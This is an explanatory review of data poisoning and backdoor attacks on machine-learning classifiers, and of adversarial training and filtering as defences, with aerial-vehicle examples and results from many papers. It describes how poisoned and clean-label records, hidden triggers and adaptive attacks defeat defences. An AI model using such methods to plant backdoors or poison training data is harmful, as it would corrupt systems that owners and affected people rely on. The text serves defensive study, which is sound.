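# Adversarial machine learning as a defence against poisoned data in military and industrial systems

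## How poisoned data changes what a system learns

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data to make the trained system misbehave. It is one branch of adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and models that work on medical and financial tables. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers, cites a survey that found poisoning to be industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning.

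Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 100-2e2025), sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

### From records to parameters

Take a classifier that sorts vehicles in aerial photographs into cars, trucks and armoured vehicles. It is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Each training record pairs a photograph with a label, and a loss function turns the gap between the classifier's output and the label into a number. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the average loss over all records falls. With parameters θ, records (xᵢ, yᵢ), classifier f and loss L, training looks for

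$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This expression uses only records of trucks, so an attacker who adds or alters records changes the sum and therefore the θ that minimises it. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls.

Cinà and colleagues describe poisoning as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, the victim trains as usual on a mixture of clean and poisoned records. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing poisoned records that make the resulting model commit as many errors as possible on clean photographs. Defenders can compute this too, which is why simulated attacks are useful for building defences.

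### What the attacker wants

Availability poisoning makes the system worse at its whole task. An attacker with access to the labels might mislabel a fifth of the vehicle photographs at random, and the boundary the classifier draws between trucks and armoured vehicles would shift for every photograph. Cinà and colleagues call this kind of poisoning indiscriminate. The owner tends to notice it because accuracy falls on ordinary tests.

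Targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen inputs without affecting the system's output on others. For example, an attacker might want the system to classify a particular fuel truck, photographed from above, as a car. An attacker who controls the labels may need only a few photographs of that truck labelled "car" in the training data.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when a trigger is present. Suppose the attacker adds photographs of armoured vehicles with an orange square on the roof and labels them "truck". The square predicts the label perfectly in those photographs, so the classifier learns the association and later classifies any armoured vehicle with an orange square as a truck. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from the research agency of the US intelligence community, gives the similar example of a classifier that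 treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would raise suspicion. The agency's TrojAI programme, which develops ways to inspect finished models, calls a backdoor a trojan.

Clean-label poisoning, which can serve any of these aims, restricts the attacker to altered records whose labels look correct to a human checker, so checking labels by hand doesn't reveal it. To get the fuel truck classed as a car, the attacker takes photographs of cars and changes their pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes the network represent them much as it represents the fuel truck. Training on these photographs then extends the region the network classes as "car" to include the truck. Vassilev and colleagues regard this as the more realistic setting for supervised learning, since the people who supply data often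 have no control over how it is labelled, though clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records to work.

A small experiment shows how differently these attacks affect ordinary test scores. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained simple classifiers on 8,000 pictures of handwritten digits. When they gave 20% of the pictures random wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression, a basic linear method, fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. A random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. They then stamped a white square of three by three pixels on 5% of the pictures and relabelled those as zeros. The random forest, which had coped best with the wrong labels, scored 94.80% on clean pictures, against 94.75% without any poison, but it classified every non-zero digit bearing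 the square as a zero. The images were tiny and greyscale, the trigger was crude and visible, and 5% is a generous share for an attacker to poison. But a good test score fails to rule out a backdoor in other settings too, because an ordinary test set contains no triggers.

### Poisoning and evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input after the classifier has been trained, for instance by painting a pattern on a truck's roof that makes this particular classifier label the truck a car. The attacker does not change the training data, so every training record may be genuine.

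Adversarial training was first developed to defend against evasion, not poisoned training data. In the original method, the developer repeatedly generates altered photographs that fool the partly trained model and adds them to the training set with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues list it among the mitigations for evasion and note that it requires more computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean data. The method depends on correct labels, so if the labels in the set are already poisoned, it reinforces the wrong answers. Researchers later adapted the idea to poisoning by simulating poisoned records during training, a different procedure that is also called adversarial training.

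Backdoor attacks are easily confused with evasion because the attacker, after tampering with the training data, must also present a trigger to the finished model, and that second step looks just like evasion. An evasion attacker searches for a flaw in an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor attacker put the flaw there and knows in advance what sets it off.

### Where a defender can act

Cinà and colleagues divide defences into six families, which fall at four points in the life of a model.

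| Point | What the defender does | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Finds suspicious records and removes or down-weights them | The training data, and for many methods a clean reference set |
| During training | Changes the procedure so that a few records cannot move the model far | The training data and control of training |
| On the finished model | Looks for a backdoor, tries to reconstruct its trigger, repairs the model | Usually the model's weights (its learned parameters), and often a clean reference set |
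| On each input in use | Screens incoming photographs for triggers | Access to the inputs before the model acts on them, and often clean examples for comparison |

A clean reference set is data, or a collection of models, that the defender knows to be unpoisoned. A method can easily assume that such a set exists, but it can be hard to get. For example, one early filter compares the model's accuracy with and without a given record and discards the record if including it lowers accuracy. If the test data used to measure accuracy comes from the same source as the suspect records, the attacker may have tampered with it too.

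Where a defender can act depends on who trained the model. An air force that collects photographs from outside and trains its own classifier can act at all four points. If it gives its photographs to a contractor to train the classifier, it loses control of training, and filtering the photographs beforehand does not protect against a contractor who adds poisoned ones. It can still check accuracy on photographs it kept back, but a backdoored model passes that check. A buyer who can only query a model on somebody else's server can neither control training nor inspect the weights.

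Some defences used during training are proven to withstand a limited number of poisoned records. The defender splits the records into separate groups, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. If adding a record does not change the other groups, one poisoned record can affect only one model. Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, with 40 voting for "armoured vehicle" and 10 for "truck". An attacker would have to change 15 votes to force a tie, which would take at least 15 poisoned records, however cleverly designed. The guarantee therefore covers that photograph against up to 14 poisoned records. Each model trains on only a fiftieth of the data, which usually reduces accuracy.

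Filtering data before training offers no such guaranteed minimum. Vassilev and colleagues report that it works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Using less poison makes an attack harder to detect but somewhat less effective.

### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unmanipulated inputs. If the vehicle classifier gets 940 of 1,000 clean photographs right, its clean accuracy is 94%.

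Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. To measure it for the orange square, a tester pastes the square onto 200 photographs of cars and armoured vehicles and counts how many the model labels "truck". If it labels 190 that way, the rate is 95%. The tester leaves out real trucks because the model would label them "truck" anyway. Attack success rate should be read alongside accuracy on ordinary images, since a defence could bring the rate to zero by wrecking the classifier. A good defence doesn't have to reach exactly zero, because an unpoisoned model also occasionally mistakes an armoured vehicle for a truck.

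The false positive rate is the share of harmless records or models that a detector wrongly flags. Even a low rate can mean that most of the flagged items are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs are poisoned, and a filter catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 5%. The filter also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless photographs, so about 85% of the 585 photographs it flags are harmless.

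Most detectors produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. ROC-AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1.0 perfect. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three poisoned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The poisoned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But any threshold low enough to catch all three poisoned models also flags the clean one at 0.6, giving a false positive rate of 33%. A high ROC-AUC therefore does not show that a detector can catch enough poisoned models at a false positive rate the operator can accept.

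### The attacker who knows the defence

All these numbers depend on which attack the tester ran. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of evasion defences, defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who makes use of that knowledge and whom only the threat model restricts. (A threat model is the list of things the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do.)

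Almost any defence can look effective when tested against an attacker who is unaware of it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) proposes a form of adversarial training against poisoning, which does extremely well against such attackers. They compute their poison on a stand-in model trained in the ordinary way, so it is poorly matched to a victim model trained differently. The paper adds that most changes to the training procedure would have the same effect, even a different learning rate, which nobody would call a defence. It also notes that researchers have tested poisoning defences against adaptive attacks less rigorously than they have tested evasion defences.

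Some poisoning defences hold up against adaptive attackers, who know how the defence works and design their attack around it. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes a defence that splits the training data into groups and relies on the poison collecting in a few of them. The adaptive attacker runs the same splitting program first, then spreads the poison evenly over the groups. The defence succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios against an unaware attacker and in 20 of 24 against the adaptive one. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes a defence that separates records by how far their loss falls at a late stage of training. Its adaptive attacker designs a trigger that makes the loss on poisoned records fall much as it does on clean ones. The defence cut this attack's success rate from 99.8% to 1.4%, while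 accuracy on clean data fell from 94.8% to 93.6%.

In both papers, the people who built the defence also built the attack on it, which is a reason for caution. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round all thirteen published evasion defences they tested, although the developers had tried adaptive tests of their own. The 1.4% is best read as the result of one adaptive attack, and a better attack could achieve more.

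The threat model also limits where these results apply. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes an attacker who can see the whole clean dataset and knows the model's architecture, but cannot interfere with training once the poisoned data is released. The 2023 paper assumes much the same. This attacker is strong by laboratory standards, but a contractor who trains the model is stronger because they can interfere with training, so the results do not carry over to outsourced training.

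### Conditions of real use

Operational conditions are those of real use, with changing data, live sensors, limited time and an opponent who adapts. A defence can fail under them even without a clever attacker. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) attributes many such failures to sensitivity to the dataset, the task, the model's architecture or the defence's own settings. For the vehicle classifier, the first snow or a new camera might make harmless photographs look unusual beside last summer's reference set. The filter would then flag more of them, and analysts would have more alarms to check in the same number of hours.

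Owners keep retraining their models because of those same changes, and outside the laboratory, poison has got in through retraining. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training, and the cases they document all involve systems that went on learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to shift Gmail's spam filter. In another incident, somebody submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform until VirusTotal misclassified it. In each case, the attackers made their poison after the first model was in use, whereas a laboratory test usually trains once on a fixed dataset.

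## An image classifier trained against simulated poisoning

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, a 2021 paper by Jonas Geiping, Liam Fowl and colleagues, adapts adversarial training to defend against poisoning. It deals with image classifiers and mainly with targeted attacks. DARPA's GARD programme helped to fund the work. Newer attacks and measurements have since changed how its results should be read.

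### From evasion to poisoning

Ordinary adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\Delta\in S} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\Delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and 𝔼 is the average over pictures drawn from the source 𝒟. As before, θ stands for the parameters of the classifier f, and L for the loss. Δ is a change to the pixels, and S is the set of changes the developer wants the model to withstand, usually all those that change no pixel value by more than a budget ε. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for each picture, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these worst losses.

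A poisoner works on the training data instead. Take the fuel truck again, and call its photograph x_t. The attacker wants the finished model to give it the false label y_t, "car", and so looks for altered training pictures x_p that solve

$$\min_{x_p}\; L\big(f_{\theta(x_p)}(x_t),\,y_t\big)$$

where θ(x_p) means the parameters that come out of training on a dataset containing x_p. A defender who knew the target could cancel the attack by making changes Δ of their own to the same training pictures. Since they don't know it, they draw stand-in targets from their own data and average over them:

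$$\max_{\Delta\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_t,y_t)}\Big[\min_{x_p} L\big(f_{\theta(x_p+\Delta)}(x_t),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

The inner minimization now represents the simulated poisoner, who tries to make the false label fit the target. The outer maximization represents the defender, who tries to make that label fit badly, whatever the target. Geiping and colleagues replace the outer step with a simpler one that serves the same purpose, which is to train the model to give the target its true label.

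### One training step

Solving the nested problem exactly would mean retraining the whole model for every candidate poison. Instead, the method approximates the solution within each training step, using one batch of 128 images.

1. The program splits the batch at random. Each picture has a 75% chance of playing a poison, so on average 96 play poisons and 32 play targets.
2. It chooses a false label for the targets, namely the commonest label among the 96, say "car". Real attackers also take their poisons from the class in which they want the target to land.
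3. It alters the pixels of the 96 pictures by gradient matching, an attack that several of the same researchers had published earlier. A gradient gives the direction in which training on some pictures would move the parameters. The program works out the direction for the 32 targets under the label "car", then adjusts the 96 pictures until training on them, under their own labels, would push the parameters in much the same direction.
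4. It puts the two parts back together, with every picture under its original label, and updates the model once on the whole batch.

The simulated poisons therefore push the model towards classifying the targets as "car", while the correctly labelled targets counteract this in the same update. Step 3 takes only five rounds of adjustment, against 250 in the original attack. The defender can use fewer rounds because the program attacks the actual model being trained, whereas a real attacker has to approximate it with a substitute model.

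Geiping and colleagues also examined how trained models represent the pictures internally. In an undefended model, the poisons clustered around the target and caused the model to assign it to their class. A defended model instead assigned the poisons close to the target to the target's class, despite their labels. In effect, it treated them as mislabelled pictures of that class.

The method needs no clean reference set and no knowledge of the real target. However, the defender must choose ε in advance, and the analysis assumes that the attacker cannot interfere with training.

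### Attack success, accuracy and time

The experiments trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes such as planes, dogs and ships. In most experiments, the attacker altered 500 of the pictures (1%), changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the target the label the attacker had chosen.

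| Attack | What the victim trained | Success without defence | Success when the defence simulated the same attack | Success when the defence simulated gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole model, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole model, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pre-trained model | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer of a pre-trained model | 100% | 10% | 0% |
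| Poison Frogs | Last layer of a pre-trained model | 100% | 15% | 0% |

The last column is the most useful to a defender, who won't know which attack to expect. Training against gradient matching also stopped Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs, which place poisoned images close around the target in the model's internal representation.

Most of these attackers adapted to the defence by training their stand-in model with it, the best tactic the team found. For MetaPoison, the team instead downloaded ready-made poisoned datasets, so that row covers only an attacker unaware of the defence. Each zero comes from just 20 trials, and an attack that really works 14% of the time would still fail in all 20 about one time in 20. In a separate test that the team set up to suit an older attack, Convex Polytope, the defence only cut the success rate from 90% to 40%.

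Clean accuracy in the from-scratch test fell from 92.01% to 88.32%, so the model made about 46% more errors on ordinary pictures. Training on one graphics card took 4 hours 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes. At that ratio, a model that normally trains in a week would take about four months.

Geiping and colleagues compared the method with other defences against Bullseye Polytope, for a victim who retrains only the last layer:

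| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 |
| Spectral signatures (filter) | 0% | 92.09% | 9 |
| Activation clustering (filter) | 0% | 91.34% | 7 |
| Deep k-NN (filter) | 75% | 91.94% | 209 |
| Differentially private training, highest noise | 85% | 69.78% | 8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ε = 8 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 |
| Training on simulated poison | 10% | 88.64% | 40 |

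Two filters did better than simulated poisoning in every column of the table. The setting suited them, since 500 images clustered around one point are easy to spot, and the team gave the spectral-signatures filter the exact number of poisons, which no real defender would know. When the victim trained from scratch and the attacker used gradient matching, simulated poisoning protected much better than the filters did. Differentially private training, which limits each update and adds noise to it so that no small group of records has much influence, ruined accuracy before it gave any real protection. Ordinary adversarial training also stopped the attack, but it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points.

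The protection depends heavily on how much of each training batch is used as simulated poison. When the share was half instead of three quarters, the attack in this table still succeeded 70% of the time, and when it was a quarter, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. Later users of the model also keep some of the protection. When the team trained a base model on simulated poison and then retrained its last layer in the ordinary way on poisoned data, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials.

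The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* still rates most defences applied during training as largely ineffective against clean-label poisoning. It bases this rating on papers from 2021 and 2022, so it adds no new test of this method.

### What the average hides

All these success rates are averages over randomly drawn targets. A rate of 10% could mean that the attacker gets any picture through one time in ten, or that a tenth of the pictures get through every time. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, which matters to someone worried about one particular fuel truck.

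In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the success rate of attacks varied on undefended models. They ran gradient matching against 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10, testing each combination of picture and false label eight times, with nine possible false labels per picture. On average, 78.94% of the attacks succeeded. But 58.67% of the combinations succeeded in all eight trials, and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them.

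The researchers could partly predict which pictures were vulnerable without running an attack. They trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often the models labelled each test picture correctly over all 40 passes through the data. A picture that the models label correctly early and consistently is well inside its class, so a few hundred poisoned training pictures are less likely to change how it is classified. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on one car picture that was labelled correctly in 99.9% of these checks, and 90% of the time on another that was labelled correctly in 68%. Among planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 pictures most often labelled correctly and 93.83% of the time on the 50 least often labelled correctly.

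Part of that gap may not come from poisoning, because the least steady pictures include some that a clean model already gets wrong. Across all ten classes, the clean model gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations, so attacks on those would count as successes even without poisoning. Xu and colleagues ran the attacks on all 9,000 combinations but removed these 1,135 from their finer analysis. Other results are harder to explain this way. On the ten steadiest pictures, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. On the ten least steady, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 pictures, was enough for a 70% success rate.

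The finished model's confidence cannot replace this record. In one comparison, two groups of plane pictures both had final confidence above 99.8%, but attacks succeeded on 46.8% of one group and 90.5% of the other.

Computing this record requires a clean copy of the training data, which the owner of suspect data lacks. A second measure needs only the weights of a clean model. It finds the smallest single training step that would make the model give a picture the false label, and takes 1.3 seconds to cover all nine labels for one picture. It also separates easy false labels from hard ones, with some mistakes.

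On TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the record of past predictions was a poor guide to which pictures were vulnerable. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of attempts against the pictures with the steadiest predictions and 25.0% against those with the least steady, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pictures per class, 500, which left the models poorly trained. They tested no defence, so it is still unknown whether simulated poisoning protects the most exposed pictures as well as the average one, and 20 random targets are too few to tell.

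### Small changes to every picture

Against availability poisoning, the ordinary version of adversarial training helps, and there is a proof that explains why. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, consider a clean-label attacker who may change every training picture slightly. Let x be an original picture and x̂ its poisoned version, with a difference of at most ε between them. Then x lies somewhere in the neighbourhood of x̂, so the worst loss anywhere in that neighbourhood is at least as large as the loss at x:

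$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert x'-\hat{x}\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)$$

Averaged over all pictures, the left side is the loss on clean data, which the owner cares about, and the right side is the quantity that adversarial training on the poisoned data minimises. Adversarial training therefore lowers an upper bound on the clean loss, even though the owner never has the clean pictures.

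The argument requires the owner's ε to be at least as large as the attacker's. If it is smaller, the original may lie outside the neighbourhood, and the ceiling no longer holds. If it is much larger, the ceiling may be too high to be useful. In the experiments, the best values of the owner's ε were somewhat lower than the proof suggests, at about 0.25 to 0.4 for four attacks with a budget of 0.5 (measured as the total change to a picture).

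A toy problem in the same paper shows why adversarial training protects against poisoning and why it reduces accuracy on clean data. Each item belongs to one of two classes and has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus many weak features that average +0.01 or −0.01. Every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is right about 92% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature in the training data by 0.02, far less than the noise, the sign of its average reverses. The classifier that best fits the poisoned data scores 50% on clean items, the same as chance. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features, since changes of that size could reverse them. The strong feature alone gives about 84%, eight points below the best classifier, because the weak features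 also carry real information about the class.

Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs in which one of six attacks had changed every picture by at most 8 brightness levels. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on clean test pictures was between 9.40% and 61.35%, depending on the attack, compared with 94.62% when the training pictures were not poisoned. With adversarial training, its accuracy was between 82.84% and 86.74% on the same test pictures. Adversarial training on unpoisoned pictures gave 85.18%, so the poison did hardly any further damage and nearly all the remaining loss of accuracy came from the defence itself.

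Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tried a more damaging attack on the same data, again with every picture poisoned. For example, they altered pictures of dogs until a model trained on clean data classified them as cats, but kept the label "dog". A network trained on such pictures learns to associate cat-like features with the label "dog", so it labels real cats as dogs. Accuracy on clean test pictures fell from 94.56% to 7.25%. Adversarial training raised it to 83.01%. Differentially private training reached 24.61%, and mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and takes little compute, reached 15.86%. None of the other defences exceeded 12%.

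Fowl and colleagues cite an even greater loss of accuracy for larger models. Adversarial training cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a bigger network, from 76.13% to 47.91% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. These figures come from a public code repository and involve no poisoned data, so an owner would lose this accuracy even if nobody attacked. The team expects poisoned data to make the drop worse.

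Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends heavily on the poisoning rate. Fowl and colleagues imagined a social media company that alters all its users' photographs so that outsiders who copy them can't train on them. In that case the company is the attacker and the copier needs the defence. A factory or an air force with mostly honest suppliers would face a lower poisoning rate. Ordinary training with no defence scored 92.20% when half the CIFAR-10 pictures were poisoned and 85.34% when nine tenths were. Even the lower score was better than that of adversarial training on the fully poisoned set. The poisoned pictures were close to useless for training, but they did little harm to what the network learned from the clean ones. Adversarial training would therefore probably reduce accuracy more than this attack would, even for an owner with only a modest share of clean data.

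People who want to protect their pictures from copying have since designed poison to survive adversarial training. They call the poisoned pictures unlearnable examples. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes a method that computes the poison on a stand-in model that has gone through adversarial training, as the adaptive attackers did against simulated poisoning. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that earlier poisons of this kind work only while the defender's ε is less than half the attacker's, and presents a newer poison that also works at larger values of ε. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training on pictures with another recent poison reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the original pictures.

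These results are consistent with the 2021 proof, which guarantees an upper bound on the clean loss but doesn't establish how low training can bring that bound. An attacker can therefore aim for poison that keeps the bound high. An owner who matches the attacker's ε can no longer rely on getting the 83% to 87% accuracy that Tao and colleagues measured.

### When the labels are false

Everything described so far depends on correct labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) reports experiments in which conventional adversarial training did not protect adequately against false labels. The paper's method, FLORAL, simulates flipped labels instead of altered pixels.

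It builds on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find. The boundary depends on a fairly small number of training records, called support vectors, and each has a weight that shows how strongly it affects the boundary. In every round, the simulated attacker flips the labels of a few records chosen at random from those with the largest weights. The model then takes one step towards the best boundary for the altered labels, which changes the weights for the next round.

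Flipped labels among the support vectors do more damage and are harder to notice than flips far from the boundary. Bal and colleagues therefore reject the alternative of copying the min-max objective and flipping whichever labels raise the loss most, because those labels belong to records far from the boundary. A flipped label there looks like an outlier, which a support vector machine tolerates, so the model would be trained against a weak attacker.

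Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL also neutralises false labels already in the data. As the number of false labels grew, it stayed more accurate than the other robust methods they tried and than RoBERTa, a language model they trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The basic method handles two classes, and the researchers extend it to several classes and to neural networks.

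## Adversarial training against hidden triggers

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. A backdoor trigger is also a change to the input, so this training might make the classifier ignore it. In some experiments it does, but in others it makes the backdoor stronger. The result depends largely on how well the changes simulated in training match the trigger.

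### When the simulated changes cover the trigger

If the simulated changes include adding the orange square to the armoured vehicle's roof, the reasoning in Tao and colleagues' proof applies here too. The loss on the photograph with the square can't exceed the worst loss across those changes, which adversarial training lowers. Training therefore also pushes the classifier to label the vehicle correctly when the square is present. The poisoned records have the opposite effect because they pair the square with the label "truck", but clean records usually far outnumber them.

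Adversarial training can also weaken a trigger that lies outside the set. The program alters the poisoned photographs along with the clean ones. If those changes blur or bend the square, it becomes a less reliable clue to the label "truck".

Neither effect helps if the permitted changes are too small or of the wrong kind. A black-and-white checkerboard of three by three pixels can shift a pixel by up to 255 brightness levels. If the program can change each pixel by at most 8 levels, it can neither draw the checkerboard on a clean picture nor erase it from a poisoned one, so the checkerboard still perfectly predicts the attacker's label.

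### Four triggers and four kinds of change

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against four attacks. BadNets stamps a small checkerboard on the picture. The label-consistent attack puts a pattern in all four corners and also disturbs the rest of the picture, so that the network depends more on the pattern. Blended lays a faint image of Hello Kitty over the whole picture, and WaNet warps the picture slightly. The attacker poisoned 0.5% of the training data for BadNets and the label-consistent attack, and 5% for Blended and WaNet.

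The team trained ResNet-18 against four kinds of simulated change. Two kinds altered pixel values, one with a limit on the change to each pixel (4 to 16 levels) and the other with a limit on the total change. Spatial training moved pixels to slightly different positions. Perceptual training limited how much a picture's representation inside a network could change, as an approximation of what a person would notice.

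Training with changed pixel values worked badly against the checkerboard trigger. With a budget of 12 levels, accuracy fell to about 80% and the backdoor still succeeded every time. The backdoor's success rate dropped close to zero only at 16 levels, where accuracy was about 70%. Spatial training stopped the same trigger at the smallest spatial setting, with accuracy near 85%. For Blended, a pixel budget of 4 levels was enough, while spatial training left the attack working about 80% of the time. Pixel, spatial and perceptual changes each easily stopped WaNet, the least visible of the four triggers.

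The program has to search for the worst permitted change, which takes time, so Gao and colleagues checked whether random changes would do as well.

| Trigger | Changes during training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | None | 94.82% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Random spatial | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Checkerboard | Worst-case spatial | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Blended | None | 94.50% | 98.47% |
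| Blended | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended | Worst-case pixel values | 87.17% | 4.56% |

At about the same accuracy, worst-case changes protected far better. Stronger random changes reduced attack success further but also cost more accuracy.

Gao and colleagues conjecture that spatial training works against patches because moving pixels easily distorts a patch. *SFIBA* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack, offers some support by describing backdoors with fixed triggers as highly sensitive to the trigger's position and shape. A faint picture spread over the whole image presumably stays recognisable when its pixels move a little.

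### The hybrid and its cost

To cover both patches and whole-picture triggers, Gao and colleagues combined pixel changes of up to 2 levels with the smallest spatial setting, and called this composite adversarial training. They compared it with four other defences against seven variants of the same four attacks. Each figure below is an average over the seven variants.

| Defence | Needs clean data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
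|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.41% | 97.24% | 75.89% | 97.85% |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 92.17% | 79.00% | 60.29% | 43.90% |
| Neural attention distillation | Yes | 88.20% | 7.77% | 61.80% | 20.80% |
| Differentially private training | No | 70.74% | 75.51% | 23.24% | 48.00% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | No | 80.48% | 61.16% | 64.32% | 45.09% |
| Composite adversarial training | No | 81.60% | 2.44% | 56.18% | 5.46% |

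The hybrid gave the lowest average attack success on both datasets, and it needs no clean reference set. But it more than tripled the number of errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, and one version of Blended still succeeded 22.88% of the time. An owner with some trustworthy pictures might prefer neural attention distillation, which retrains the suspect model to imitate a cleaner copy of itself. Distillation lost about half as much accuracy as the hybrid on CIFAR-10.

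The team also designed an adaptive attack, but ran it only against adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 8 levels, not against the hybrid. It succeeded less than 3% of the time, but this was a fairly weak test, because the attack's best result even against ordinary training was 48.68%. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger is itself only a slight adversarial change to the picture, yet adversarial training did not reduce its success.

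### When robust training strengthens the backdoor

In 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training made models more vulnerable to backdoors. They put a small sticker on training pictures from one class, left the labels correct, and then trained the same network with and without adversarial training.

| Pictures | Accuracy, ordinary training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
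|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 17.2% | 98.8% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 64.1% | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 3.9% | 55.5% | 65.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a trigger of a single pixel succeeded 69.8% of the time after adversarial training, against 31.1% after ordinary training.

Their explanation resembles the toy problem that Tao and colleagues analysed, in which adversarial training makes a classifier ignore weak features and rely on strong ones. If the sticker appears only on correctly labelled ships, an ordinary network can classify those pictures by their weak features, without using the sticker. An adversarially trained network relies more on strong features, including the sticker.

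There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the effect. Weng and colleagues relied on maps of which pixels influenced the network's output, and a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected that the analysis used only one example image. One of the team's own results also fits the mechanism poorly. They don't regard removing the blue from a small region as a strong visible feature, yet a trigger that did only this succeeded on CIFAR-10 72.4% of the time after adversarial training and 33.5% of the time after ordinary training.

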